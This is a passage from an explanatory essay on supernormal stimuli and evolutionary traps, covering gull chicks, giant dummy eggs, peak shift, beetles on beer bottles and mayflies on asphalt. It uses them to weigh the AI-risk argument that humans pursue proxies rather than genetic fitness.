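# Supernormal Stimuli and Engineered Superstimuli: Do They Show That Humans Pursue Proxies Rather Than Fitness?

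## The argument from exaggerated cues, and two ways to read it

A supernormal stimulus draws a stronger response from an animal than the natural stimulus for which the response evolved. The Dutch ethologist Niko Tinbergen coined the term after experiments in which birds preferred dummy eggs larger and brighter than their own. Many writers now apply the idea to people and call a product a superstimulus when it works on human appetites in the same way, with sweets, pornography and video games as the usual examples. Some of these writers, especially in the debate on the risks of artificial intelligence, also treat the products as evidence about human nature. They argue that if people reliably take the exaggerated version, then evolution gave humans a liking for things that used to go with having descendants, but not the goal of having descendants.

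The most common example in that debate is a candy bar. In *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, claimed that a candy bar contains more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than anything in the environment in which humans evolved, and so matches human taste buds more strongly than any food that shaped them. He argued that tastiness used to go with healthy food, but manufacturers worked backwards from the taste and produced it without the health. He put much of the blame on the market, where a firm can take customers from its rivals by making its product slightly more tempting but has less reason to make it healthier, because nobody can taste healthfulness.

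The claim is wrong for individual ingredients. Honey is about four-fifths sugar, more than most candy bars, and bone marrow is mostly fat. Hunter-gatherers lacked cheap food that combined sugar, fat and salt and was available all year. The argument still holds after this correction, but it then depends on combination and supply as much as on intensity.

### Fitness, cues and proxies

Fitness here means inclusive genetic fitness, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton defined in 1964. It is a person's success in passing on their genes through their own offspring and those of relatives, with relatives counted in proportion to their kinship. A person shares on average half of their genes by descent with a child and a quarter with a niece, so an aunt whose help lets four extra nieces survive does as well as a mother of two. A gene spreads when its carriers leave more copies than carriers of rival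 genes do, so two surviving children is a good result in a population that averages one and a poor result in a population that averages five.

A cue is a detectable feature, such as redness, size or sweetness, that an animal responds to because it was once associated with something useful. *Life in fluctuating environments*, a paper on how organisms cope with change, ties the value of a cue to how much it reduces uncertainty about a later state of the environment. As an invented example, suppose half the plants in a forest taste sweet, and nine in ten of the sweet ones are good to eat, compared with one in ten of the others. Before tasting a plant, an animal has one bit of uncertainty about whether it is good to eat. Tasting it leaves about 0.47 bits, so sweetness provides roughly half a bit of information. In a shop where sweet and unsweet foods are equally likely to be nourishing, sweetness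 provides no information about nourishment, but it tastes as good as before.

A proxy is something an organism is motivated to pursue that was correlated with reproductive success in its ancestors' environment. Animals detect cues but don't necessarily pursue them. Lengthening days are a cue for a bird that breeds in spring, but the bird doesn't pursue long days. Sex is a proxy. Sweetness is both a cue and a proxy, which is one reason food dominates this debate.

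### The argument in steps

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Natural selection favoured genes that raised the fitness of their carriers.
2. It did so by building responses to cues, and not by giving animals the aim of raising their fitness.
3. Products now satisfy those responses without the benefit that used to come with them.
4. People choose the products.
5. So people pursue the proxies and not fitness.

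Few people in the debate dispute the first two premises. *Trying to align humans with inclusive genetic fitness*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, supports the second by noting that Gregor Mendel worked out the basis of genetics only in the 1860s and that Hamilton's concept followed a century later. Hunger and lust are vastly older, and our ancestors could not have wanted to maximise a quantity that nobody had yet conceived of.

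Premise 3 makes a separate empirical claim about each product. Premise 4 is loosely true of nearly everyone, but the argument needs people to choose the products so often, or with so much harm to their fitness, that concern for fitness cannot explain the choice. Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) asserts that nobody who deliberately aimed at maximising their fitness would ever eat a cookie unless they were starving. That is too strong, since a single cookie would barely affect such a person's fitness and refusing one at a friend's table might do more harm.

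That essay's title comes from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who proposed that individual organisms are better thought of as executing adaptations than as maximising fitness. Yudkowsky argues that a taste bud has no built-in purpose. It exists because many generations of ancestors who liked sugar ate fruit and had children, and it still responds to sugar whether or not eating it now helps people reproduce.

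Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, restated the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page of the book's online supplement, explains why selection would produce an appetite for certain tastes rather than for nutrition itself. An appetite for nutrition would have required genes for a concept of health, genes for knowing which flavours mark healthy food, and genes connecting this knowledge to appetite. Genes that merely connected the taste of sugar to an existing reward system were far easier for selection to find, and they worked. On their account, squirrels hoard nuts simply because they have an urge to, perhaps without knowing that winter is coming.

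Yudkowsky and Soares call human desires "proxies of proxies" because flavour went with nutrition, and nutrition went with fitness. The phrase is useful because either link can break while the other holds. The sweetness of a candy bar is an accurate sign of sugar, but sugar, once scarce, is now so plentiful that more of it does harm. Sucralose breaks the link between taste and nutrient because it is sweet but supplies no sugar. Yudkowsky and Soares add that greater intelligence and better technology pull proxies further from their origin, and they expect the same of AI systems that grow powerful after training.

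### Two readings

On the proxy reading, these cases show that humans want the proxies themselves and not fitness. Soares argues for this reading in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022). He asks the reader to imagine an offer to replace all enjoyment of scenery and art with a mechanism that serves survival more efficiently, with compensation for any lost attractiveness to mates. Someone who cared only about fitness would accept. He then proposes a harsher trade, in which the reader dies at once and an entity made from the same atoms works as hard as it can to spread the reader's genes. Almost nobody would find this attractive. Soares grants that many people want children and love them, but he points out that parents love the child itself and would probably go on loving a child who somehow gave up having a genome.

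Neither of these thought experiments involves a superstimulus. They support the modest claim that no ordinary person treats fitness as the one aim that overrides all others, and that claim would hold even if engineered superstimuli did not exist. Products such as candy bars add evidence from actual choices about how far people will follow a proxy once it is no longer useful, which thought experiments cannot supply.

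On the local-exploitation reading, candy and pornography exploit single cues while most of the behaviour that matters for fitness stays intact. *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* argues that most people want children and not merely sex. They accept the pain and expense of having them, and many who cannot conceive go through IVF, which someone motivated only by sexual pleasure would have no reason to do. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Jacob Cannell estimates that humans are more than ten thousand times as successful as a typical great ape species. He credits a layered design in which many drives back one another up, so that failures in many individuals do not matter for the species.

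Commenters under Cannell's essay replied that selection acts on a gene's share of the population, not on the number of humans alive, and that people who could raise more children often knowingly choose not to. The reply is theoretically sound. A simpler problem with using population size as evidence is that both sides should expect eight billion people, because proxies that tracked fitness well until recently would also have produced a large population.

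Defenders of the local-exploitation reading do not have to claim that anyone calculates their fitness, and they can accept the first four premises and even the modest form of the fifth. They reject the stronger conclusion that people are attached only to the proxies and would follow them away from survival and children as readily as towards them. People have many proxies at once, including hunger, lust, love of children, loyalty to kin and fear of death. If one goes wrong, the others may still keep behaviour roughly directed towards survival and children. Whether they do depends on the products and on how cues fail.

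### Exaggeration, imitation and separation

A cue can fail through exaggeration, when something presents it more strongly than nature does. The candy bar is the standard human case. A cue can also fail through imitation, when something else copies it. *Comparative cognition for conservationists* gives the example of plastic waste, whose colour, shape and motion often resemble those of prey, so that fish, turtles, seabirds and marine mammals swallow it and die. The plastic only has to look enough like food to be eaten, even if real food looks more so. Finally, a cue can fail through separation, when an organism obtains the reward without its usual result. Contraception is the plainest example, because it allows sex without conception.

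Contraception is not a superstimulus, though lists of superstimuli often include it. A supernormal stimulus draws a stronger response than the natural one, as when a bird prefers a larger egg. A condom or a pill does not make a partner more attractive. It changes the consequence of sex, and the couple understand and usually intend that change. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, his 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the economist Robin Hanson paraphrases them as holding that nobody could have predicted that humans would like ice cream, sucralose or sex with contraception. That list is reasonable in an argument about prediction, but as evidence about motive it mixes two different things. Someone who eats too much ice cream may be failing to resist a taste, whereas a couple who use contraception are carrying out a plan. Defenders of the proxy reading can fairly say that the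 plan is better evidence for their view, since it shows people deliberately keeping the proxy, sex, and refusing the result, children. But a couple who avoid having a child this year may plan to have two later, and their use of contraception alone does not show whether they do.

### Three questions for every case

The psychologist Deirdre Barrett did the most to extend the idea from animals to modern human life. In *Supernormal Stimuli* (2010), she used Tinbergen's dummies as a model for sugary drinks, pornography, television, video games and even war. She recommended self-control as the remedy, which she thought only humans are capable of because of their large brains.

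Even so, research on animals and research on humans have developed separately. Biologists speak of an evolutionary trap when a changed environment makes a once-useful cue lead animals to a harmful choice. Robertson and Blumstein (2019) describe how rapid change breaks the link between a cue and the reward that normally comes with it. *Evolution of the polycrisis* observes that researchers studying people mostly say "mismatch" instead, and suggests that this habit may have kept them from looking closely at the particular cues involved. Asking the same three questions about every case, animal or human, is a way to avoid this problem.

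*Which cue is involved, and how did it become an unreliable signal?* An answer has to include a feature that someone could measure or alter, such as sweetness or the redness of a bill, and specify whether that feature has been exaggerated, imitated or separated from what it signalled. "Junk food hijacks the brain" does not include a cue. If nobody can identify one, the product may simply be something people enjoy, and calling it a superstimulus adds nothing.

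One way to decide between the two readings is to see whether the response persists when the animal or person can tell the exaggerated cue from the real thing. If an animal eats plastic because it cannot tell it from prey, its mistake is poor evidence about what it wants. Greggor and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps*, note that animals meeting something new often fall back at first on rules that used to serve them. The first response therefore shows only that the rule exists, and what the animal does after it has had a chance to learn is better evidence. People usually know what they are buying. The proxy reading predicts that this knowledge will change little, because the buyer was after the taste all along. The local-exploitation reading predicts that it will weaken the response, or at least lead people to guard against it.

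Food shows how easily this kind of test can mislead. *Adaptation executors*, a reference page on LessWrong, argues that if taste buds tracked fitness, lettuce would taste delicious and cheeseburgers would taste bad to anyone with too many calories and too few micronutrients. Appetite plainly does not adjust this way. But that is a finding about taste buds, and a person may order the salad anyway. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that knowledge of nutrition sometimes changes what people eat, even against their cravings.

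*How much does it reduce survival or reproduction?* Lost sleep, money or health matters here only to the extent that it changes how long an individual lives or how many descendants and relatives it leaves. Yudkowsky traced a path from eating chocolate to getting fat, getting fewer dates and having fewer children, but he offered no data for any of the steps. If people are attached to the proxies alone, the losses should be large and grow as the products improve. In *Have we really forsaken natural selection?*, Katja Grace describes this standard story, which she doubts. It predicts that creatures who cared about spreading their genes would use modern wealth to raise families of fifty children, whereas humans spend it on pampered dogs and well-appointed sitting rooms. If the exploitation is local, the losses should fall mainly on a minority of heavy users, and most people who eat sweets and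 play games should have about as many children as they would have had otherwise.

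## Gull chicks, giant eggs and why exaggeration works

Most accounts of supernormal stimuli begin with Tinbergen's work on newly hatched herring gulls. A hungry chick pecks at the red patch near the tip of its parent's yellow bill, and the parent regurgitates food. The German ornithologist Friedrich Goethe had tested this patch in 1937 with four chicks and two stuffed gull heads, one with a natural bill and one whose patch he had painted yellow. Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, reports that of the four chicks, the two taken from the nest soon after hatching pecked 66 times at the head with the red patch and 26 times at the painted one. The two from an incubator pecked 115 and 32 times, respectively. No parent had fed the incubator chicks, so they had not learned that red patches lead to food.

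Four chicks are a small sample, and Goethe tried only one alternative colour. Tinbergen and his students made cardboard gull heads, varied the colour and position of the patch and the shape of the bill, and counted how often chicks pecked at each. In 1950 Tinbergen and a colleague, A. C. Perdeck, published a long series of such tests. Chicks pecked more at some models with a long, narrow bill than at models with a normal one. The most effective object they found was a thin red rod with three white rings near its pointed tip. It barely resembled a gull, but chicks pecked at it more often than at a parent's bill.

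*Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (Ross-Smith, 2009) describes the same preference in a closely related species on the island of Flat Holm in the Bristol Channel. Other gulls differ in the details. Laughing gull chicks, for example, pecked no more at a model with an extremely long, thin bill than at a standard model.

### The changing story of the red patch

In 1947, Tinbergen tested gull chicks with bills that had red, black, blue, white or yellow spots, and his original paper shows that they pecked more at the black spot than at the red one. The journalist John Whitfield set out this history in a 2009 news story for *Nature*, which Talpa quotes at length in *The red spot*. Most textbooks repeat a different version, in which the chicks pecked most at red.

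Tinbergen had presented the natural red spot much more often than any other. In a 1949 paper he concluded that the chicks had grown used to it and stopped pecking, which psychologists call habituation. When he presented red and black equally often in another experiment, the chicks pecked more at red. He used that result to calculate a correction factor for the original data, which reduced the apparent appeal of the other colours. He disclosed the correction in 1949, but his books *The Study of Instinct* (1951) and *The Herring Gull's World* (1953) gave the corrected pattern without mentioning it.

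When Tinbergen moved to Oxford, he left data sheets and models in Leiden, and they reached the Leiden biologist Carel ten Cate. Machteld, one of ten Cate's former doctoral students, recalls on a blog that ten Cate noticed discrepancies between the sheets and the published figures, and that students on one of his courses suggested repeating the experiment. Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) repeated it in *Tinbergen revisited*, using replicas of the original models. They first followed Tinbergen's actual procedure, showing the red-patched model more often than the rest. Red did not rank first, and the chicks' interest in that model declined disproportionately. The team then showed all the models equally often, which Tinbergen later claimed to have done but never did. The chicks now preferred red, and the ranking of the other models stayed the same.

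The preference for a red patch is well supported, but more by the 2009 experiment than by the famous one. In Acronym Required's *Gulled?*, a science blogger wondered whether the shortcut mattered, given that the result held. It mattered in one respect, because the corrected figures hid how readily chicks lost interest in a bill that they saw repeatedly and that never fed them. That decline is more useful than the chicks' favourite colour for debating whether animals keep pursuing an empty cue.

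Tinbergen's finding about sticklebacks has also changed in retelling, though by less. Male sticklebacks, which are small fish, turn red underneath in the breeding season and drive other males from their territories. Barrett, in a 2016 encyclopedia entry, writes that a territorial male will not attack a fish-shaped model unless its belly is red. In 1948, after putting models into more than twenty territories, Tinbergen claimed only that males attacked the red-bellied ones much more intensely than the others.

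### Oversized eggs and oversized males

Many birds that nest on the ground will roll a displaced egg back into the nest. Researchers can test what a bird accepts as an egg by leaving dummies near the nest or replacing the eggs in it. Tinbergen and H. L. Booy reported in 1937 that herring gulls would incubate blue, yellow, black and white eggs equally readily. Red eggs were an exception, because gulls throw red objects out of their nests. When Tinbergen gave a gull a red wooden egg of normal size and shape, it repeatedly began to sit down, saw the colour and pecked at the egg instead. If it did manage to sit, it settled, because it could feel the egg and no longer responded to its colour.

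Ross-Smith lists herring gulls, oystercatchers, greylag geese and pied flycatchers among the birds that respond supernormally to eggs of particular sizes or colours. In the best-known example, illustrated in *The Study of Instinct*, an oystercatcher tries to brood a giant dummy egg although a normal oystercatcher egg and a herring gull's egg are within reach.

Gerard Baerends, a pupil of Tinbergen's, did the most extensive work on eggs. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, he decorated about two hundred dummies with different patterns, and also made glass, square and giant ones. In the 1950s and 1960s he and his students replaced real eggs with them in a gull colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling to see how the birds responded. Spots and colour had little effect compared with size and shape. Gulls ignored a flat egg beside the nest and showed little interest in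 square ones, but they worked hard to retrieve big objects with rounded corners.

These experiments do not support the claim, common in popular accounts, that birds abandon their own eggs for giant ones. In one such story, small songbirds leave their pale blue eggs for bright blue dummies with black polka dots, so large that the birds keep sliding off. When Baerends swapped the eggs, the gull had none of its own in the nest to desert. Tests that put two eggs in front of a bird show which one it approaches or tries to cover first, but not whether it would leave the other to go cold during the weeks of incubation.

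A study of a different gull suggests that a bird can choose one egg without rejecting another. In *Egg Recognition by the Laughing Gull* (1940), Noble and Lehrman studied a colony of more than five hundred birds in New Jersey. They placed two nests side by side at a bird's nest site, one holding ordinary gull eggs and the other an alternative clutch. In six tests the alternative was plaster eggs that matched real ones in size, colour and pattern, and the birds chose the real eggs every time. In four tests it was paler gull eggs, and the birds hesitated, sat on the pale eggs, and then rolled their own eggs in with them. Noble and Lehrman did not test oversized eggs, so a bird might still treat a giant egg differently.

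Tinbergen warned against reading too much into choice tests, because an animal often reacts to whichever dummy it sees first, and one dummy may arouse a response that the animal then directs at another. He generally preferred to present dummies one after another, with rests in between so that excitement from a strong stimulus did not carry over to a weak one.

Preferences for exaggerated size also appear in courtship. In 1989 the biologist William Rowland presented female sticklebacks from a marine population with two dummy males of different sizes. A carousel moved the dummies in circles, roughly as a courting male would move, and the females followed them as they normally follow males. They followed the larger dummy more, even though it was 25 per cent longer than the largest males in their population. They divided their attention in proportion to the size of the dummies, and the relative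 area that each presented to view best predicted the division. If one fish is 25 per cent longer than another and has the same proportions, it presents about 56 per cent more area. A female who divided her following strictly by area would give the larger fish about 61 per cent of it and the smaller fish 39 per cent, which is a clear preference but far from a total fixation on the larger one.

### Why a crude dummy works at all

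Tinbergen's explanation starts from sign stimuli, the few features of a situation that trigger a particular innate response. The animal's other perceptions of the situation don't affect that response. (Sign stimuli are cues, in the sense used earlier.) Tinbergen proposed that each such response depends on its own mechanism in the nervous system, which he called an innate releasing mechanism.

The English ornithologist David Lack found that a territorial robin attacked a tuft of red breast feathers but ignored a complete mounted young robin whose breast was still brown. Similarly, male sticklebacks courted a crude dummy with the swollen belly of a female full of eggs and paid little attention to a real dead fish with a normal belly.

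Each response has its own mechanism, so an animal may use a feature such as colour in one behaviour and ignore it in another. Tinbergen had assumed that grayling butterflies were colour-blind, because males chased paper butterflies of any colour equally readily. He then found that the same butterflies strongly preferred yellow and blue when they were looking for flowers. The males could see colour, but it did not affect which butterflies they chased.

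Several sign stimuli usually act together, and Tinbergen adopted the view that their effects add up. A male grayling responds most to a dark model that flutters close by. A white model that glides past draws fewer chases, but painting it dark or making it flutter makes up for the shortfall about equally well. If this holds for gull chicks, it explains how a rod with no head, eyes or yellow bill could compete with a realistic model, since a few exaggerated features can make up for missing ones.

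The fact that responses to separate features add up does not explain why the value of a feature that draws the strongest response should lie beyond anything found in nature. One might expect natural selection to have made chicks peck most at a normal bill and gulls sit most readily on a normal egg.

### Errors that cost something on one side only

The psychologist John Staddon gave an influential explanation in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli* (1975), arguing that selection acts against mistakes on one side of the normal stimulus but not the other.

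Suppose the eggs of an imaginary gull are all close to size 10, and the nest is surrounded by smaller round objects, such as pebbles and the eggs of smaller birds. A gull that sits on a pebble of size 8 wastes effort and may leave a real egg uncovered, so over many generations, gulls that avoid undersized objects will raise more chicks. But no gull lays an egg of size 15, and large, smooth, egg-shaped objects rarely turn up in nests. A gull that strongly prefers size 15 and a gull that dislikes it will therefore sit on the same eggs and raise the same number of chicks. Selection cannot favour one over the other, so the preference for larger eggs can continue past the natural range, where it is seen only when an ethologist offers the gull a giant egg.

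The argument depends on which stimuli a species' ancestors encountered. Small birds that host cuckoos, for example, encounter oversized young in their nests, and raising a large chick can reduce their reproductive success. Staddon's asymmetry also explains only why selection would not remove a preference for giant eggs. If selection has no effect above size 10, the response there could in principle rise, stay level or fall, so some other factor must make it rise.

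One possible explanation is the way sense organs work. A larger object covers more of the retina, and Rowland's females responded roughly in line with visible area. Ross-Smith describes two versions of this idea, which biologists call receiver bias. In both, a bias in an animal's senses or psychology exists before the signal that exploits it. The bias may be an accidental by-product of how a nervous system is built, or it may have evolved for another purpose, as when female fish prefer red mates because red also marks nutritious food. Either can produce preferences for things a species has never met. Female least auklets, for example, prefer males with artificial crests, although no male of their species has a natural one. Ross-Smith adds that such preferences have a direction but are not necessarily unlimited.

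### Peak shift

The other candidate comes from research on learning. An animal that learns to respond to one stimulus also responds to similar ones, though more weakly as the similarity declines, which psychologists call generalisation. In 1959 H. M. Hanson rewarded pigeons for pecking at a key lit with yellowish-green light of 550 nanometres. He gave some of them no reward when the light had a slightly longer wavelength. When he later tested the birds on a range of colours without rewards, those that had learned the distinction pecked most at about 540 nanometres, a colour he had never rewarded. Their strongest response had moved past the rewarded colour, away from the unrewarded one, an effect called peak shift.

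Kenneth Spence proposed the standard explanation in 1937. Training produces a curve of excitation that peaks at the rewarded stimulus and a smaller curve of inhibition that peaks at the unrewarded one. The animal's response to any stimulus is excitation minus inhibition. Because inhibition is stronger on the side of the rewarded stimulus nearer the unrewarded one, the response is highest on the other side.

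The imaginary gull can serve as an example. The rewarded size is 10 and the unrewarded size is 8. Both hills are bell curves with a spread (standard deviation) of 2, and inhibition has 0.6 of the strength of excitation. The net response to size *x* is then

net(*x*) = e^(−(*x* − 10)²/8) − 0.6 × e^(−(*x* − 8)²/8)

At size 10, excitation is at its maximum of 1. Size 10 is one spread away from size 8, so inhibition is 0.6 × 0.61, or about 0.36, and the net response is 0.64. At size 10.7, excitation has fallen slightly, to 0.94, but inhibition has fallen more, to 0.24, so the net response reaches its peak of 0.70. By about size 11.4, the response has dropped back to its level at size 10, and it continues to fall at larger sizes.

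The last column of the table shows what happens if excitation stays at 1 for every size above 10, which is one simple way to represent Staddon's point that selection does not act against oversized eggs.

| Size of egg | Net response, excitation falls on both sides | Net response, excitation stays level above 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 9 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 10.7 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
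| 12 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| 14 | 0.13 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

With ordinary bell curves, the gull slightly prefers an egg 7 per cent larger than normal and has no interest in one twice the normal size. Changing the numbers does not move this preference much. If inhibition is no stronger than excitation, the peak lies at most one spread beyond the rewarded size, or size 12 here. Making both curves five times as broad moves the peak only to about 12.5, and a gull with curves that broad would hardly distinguish a size 8 from a size 10. Peak shift can therefore explain a modest exaggeration, perhaps including Rowland's dummy males if the females' curves are broad, but not a taste for giant eggs.

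With the open-ended side, the response keeps rising. Excitation does not increase above size 10, so the response rises only because inhibition fades, since a giant egg resembles a pebble less than a normal egg does. This also gives a reason for the response to rise, which Staddon's argument lacked. The model predicts that the gull will be almost indifferent between sizes 14 and 20. If real gulls kept preferring the larger of two enormous eggs, there would have to be another cause, such as a stronger response to anything that fills more of the visual field.

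Hanson's pigeons acquired their curves through training, whereas newly hatched chicks have had little or no chance to learn. In a 2003 review of work on generalisation, Stefano Ghirlanda and Magnus Enquist argued that supernormal responses and peak shift are essentially the same phenomenon, whether an animal learned the response or inherited it. Ross-Smith instead places them on a continuum, according to how much the response depends on experience. She also reports that peak shift can exaggerate a feature that is already there but cannot create a liking for a new one.

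That limit matters for the red rod, since no herring gull has three white rings on its bill. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the rings worked by adding contrast. They explained the rod's shape by the chick's viewpoint, since the patch looks longer and thinner to a chick crouching below the bill. Ross-Smith tested the viewpoint explanation and found little support for it. Chicks of black-headed, laughing and ring-billed gulls also peck supernormally, although the adults of those species have no red patch, and gull chicks soon move around the nest and see the bill from other angles. She found some evidence that the chicks were responding to the rod as food, because they tended to choose food items that were red, thin or striped like it. But she could not rule out the simpler possibility that the rod happens to excite the chick's nervous system and the response has no function.

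### Cue, knowledge and cost

The cues in these experiments are unusually easy to name: the redness, thinness and contrast of a bill, the size and roundness of an egg, and the visible area of a male. Each cue misled the animals when an experimenter exaggerated it. Because experimenters could change one feature at a time, the evidence that these animals respond to features is much firmer than it usually is for people and products.

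It is less clear whether the response persists once an animal can tell the difference. Ross-Smith found that naive chicks would peck at a wide range of objects and that experience quickly changed what they pecked at. Older chicks probably responded better to realistic models because they had seen more of their parents. The chicks in Leiden lost interest in the bill that they saw most often. The ethologist Alfred Seitz found that a male cichlid fish reared alone would court something as crude as a silvery ball, while males reared with others of their species never courted any model, however accurate. But both kinds of male attacked simple dummies. Experience therefore changes some responses to cues but not others, even in the same animal.

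We learn even less about what a gull wants when it rolls a giant egg into its nest. It cannot know that the egg is wooden, and choosing the biggest egg was a safe rule among the eggs its ancestors laid. As with the turtles that swallow plastic, the mistake does not show that a gull would still choose the giant egg if it understood that nothing would hatch.

None of these experiments measured a loss of survival or offspring. Pecking at a rod uses little energy, and lesser black-backed gulls hatch with enough yolk to last about four days. Dummy eggs stayed in a nest only until the experimenter removed them. Animals suffer real harm only where false cues are part of their surroundings, as with the beetles that try to mate with discarded beer bottles.

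## Beetles on beer bottles and mayflies on asphalt

The beetles belong to *Julodimorpha*, a genus of large golden-brown jewel beetles from the drier parts of Australia. National Geographic's *Jewel beetle's misplaced affection has deadly consequences* reports that biologists still debate which species was involved. Females are larger than males and cannot fly, so a male looks for them by flying a metre or two above the ground. In September 1981, near Dongara in Western Australia, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz discovered a male trying to mate with an empty "stubby", a short brown beer bottle, according to Crew's *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle*.

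Gwynne and Rentz then found three more stubbies, two of them with males on top. They report in *Beetles on the Bottle* (1983) that they next laid four stubbies on open ground, and two attracted beetles within half an hour. Six males mounted the bottles in all, and none left until the researchers removed it. Ants were biting one male's exposed genitals, and Crew adds that another male lay dead and covered in ants.

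Gwynne and Rentz suggested that two things might attract the males: the colour of the glass and the way its small raised bumps reflect light, which resembles the reflection from the pits on a beetle's wing cases. Scientific American's *IgNobel prize winner the beetle and the beer bottle* reports that wine bottles of a different brown drew no beetles. But wine bottles also differ from stubbies in shape, so this doesn't show that colour was the reason. Staddon's asymmetry applies here too. Before people dropped bottles in the bush, a male probably met nothing large, brown and dimpled except females, so selection could not have made males more careful.

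Gwynne and Rentz proposed that the bottle works as a supernormal stimulus, or "releaser" in their wording, but they didn't test this in their two-page note. They did not put a female next to a bottle, so nobody knows which one a male would choose. They also did not measure how long an undisturbed male would stay, how many matings he would miss or how many males died.

A male that spends the breeding season on a bottle leaves no offspring. The population may be harmed much less, because a female needs only one male to find her and may lay as many fertile eggs as before if enough males are still searching. Serious harm would require bottles to occupy so many males that some females went unmated, and finding six males on four bottles is little evidence of whether that happens.

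### Why mayflies mistake a road for a river

Mayflies spend most of their lives under water as larvae, and the adults have only a short time to mate and lay their eggs in water. Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998), in *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads*, watched six species beside a mountain creek near Budapest. Females of all six also laid eggs on an asphalt road one to five metres from the creek.

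Earlier writers had supposed that wet roads shine like water, but these roads were dry. Kriska and colleagues argued that the insects find water by polarised light. Light vibrates at right angles to the direction in which it travels, and ordinary sunlight vibrates in every such direction at once. A smooth, level surface reflects the horizontal vibrations more strongly, so the light coming off a lake is partly horizontally polarised. The degree of polarisation is

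*d* = (*H* − *V*) / (*H* + *V*)

where *H* and *V* are the intensities of the horizontal and vertical vibrations. Some light also passes through the surface, scatters off whatever lies beneath and comes back out, which weakens the signal.

Suppose a surface reflects 8 units of horizontally polarized light and 1 unit of vertically polarized light, giving a *d* of 78 per cent. If pale pebbles beneath shallow water send back another 5 units of each, *d* falls to 37 per cent. If the material beneath is dark and sends back only 1 unit of each, *d* is still 64 per cent. Dark asphalt absorbs most of the light that enters it, so it can give a stronger signal than a clear stream over pale stones. A rough surface weakens the signal by scattering light in all directions.

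Shade can weaken the stream's signal further, and the creek ran mostly under trees while the road lay beneath open sky. Málnás, Polyák and colleagues (2011), in *Bridges as optical barriers and population disruptors for the mayfly Palingenia longicauda*, measured polarisation on the Tisza, a larger Hungarian river. Open water and the asphalt on a bridge both had degrees of polarisation of 30 to 50 per cent, whereas water shaded by riverside plants stayed below 10 per cent and was vertically polarised. Other mayfly species treat a surface as water once its horizontal polarisation passes roughly 15 per cent.

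### Testing the cue

Kriska and colleagues laid sheets of different materials on the road at swarming time and counted the mayflies that landed on a 10-centimetre square of each in half a minute. Over fourteen counts on one evening, 530 *Rhithrogena semicolorata* mayflies landed on shiny black plastic, 10 on shiny white plastic and 4 on aluminium foil. All three materials shine, but only the black plastic strongly polarises the light it reflects.

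On another evening, the black plastic drew 217 landings, a slightly shiny black cloth 38 and a matt white cloth 3. The slightly shiny cloth polarised light weakly, so landings increased with the strength of polarisation. With a larger species, *Epeorus silvicola*, the plastic drew 241 landings and a completely matt black cloth only 1, so darkness alone could not explain the choice. The team found no difference in temperature between the sheets, which rules out warmth as the explanation.

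These sheets still differed in several ways at once. A later experiment came closer to changing only the polarisation. *Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo* describes a 2012 test of polarised and unpolarised lights above the Danube, in which the horizontally polarised light attracted on average five to ten times as many mayflies. *Bioreplicated coatings for photovoltaic solar panels nearly eliminate light pollution* reports a test of a black surface with the texture of a rose petal, which polarises light only weakly. Mayflies landed readily on smooth black plastic beside it but almost ignored the textured surface.

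Roads also attract mayflies because they swarm under open sky and along conspicuous landmarks, and warm asphalt keeps them active later in the evening. Once a female has chosen a dark patch of asphalt, she behaves as she would over water. She flies back and forth across it, turns back at its edge, touches down several times and lays her eggs.

A female mayfly's egg packet holds 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, and every egg laid on the road dies. A female that lays her whole packet on asphalt has no offspring, which is a much greater loss than any in the laboratory and nest experiments. But Kriska and colleagues counted landings and did not estimate what share of the creek's females laid on the road, so nobody can calculate the effect on the population.

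Málnás and colleagues came closer to measuring an effect on a population. After mating, females of the long-tailed mayfly fly up to 3 or 4 kilometres upstream, which probably makes up for the distance that eggs and larvae drift down. The body of a bridge reflects almost unpolarised light, which interrupts the signal that the females follow. The team photographed both sides of one bridge once a minute for about fifty minutes during one evening's swarming. Of the mayfly sightings in the pictures, 86 per cent were on the downstream side, though a circling mayfly could be counted more than once. Some females flew up over the bridge and laid their eggs on its asphalt.

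Among shed larval skins, females outnumbered males nearly two to one downstream of the bridge, while males slightly outnumbered females upstream. Unfertilised eggs of this species develop only into females, and Málnás and colleagues suggest that females held back by the bridge produced the surplus. They add that such effects may have contributed to the species' disappearance from most of Europe. That is a conjecture from one bridge, with no counts from before it was built in 1942, and Kriska and colleagues list pollution and habitat loss among the causes of mayfly decline generally.

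### Mild, severe and fatal traps

Martin Schlaepfer and colleagues introduced the term "evolutionary trap" in 2002 for cases like these, where sudden change has made a once-useful cue misleading. The term applies only if a better choice is still open to the animal. The female mayflies near Budapest qualify because they passed over a creek a few metres away, but a mayfly with no water within reach would not.

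In a 2013 review, Bruce Robertson, Jennifer Rehage and Andrew Sih explain that a trap can arise when a poor option becomes more attractive, an attractive option becomes poorer, or both. Ecologists call a trap severe if animals prefer the worse option, and an equal-preference trap if they choose the good and bad options equally. Severity here refers to the animals' preference, not to whether the population will survive.

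A simple calculation shows what else matters. Suppose a female mayfly that lays in water leaves on average *R* daughters that survive to breed, when the population is small and larvae are not competing for space. A female that lays on asphalt leaves none. If a share *p* of females choose asphalt, the average is (1 − *p*)*R*, and the population can sustain itself only if

*p* ≤ 1 − 1/*R*

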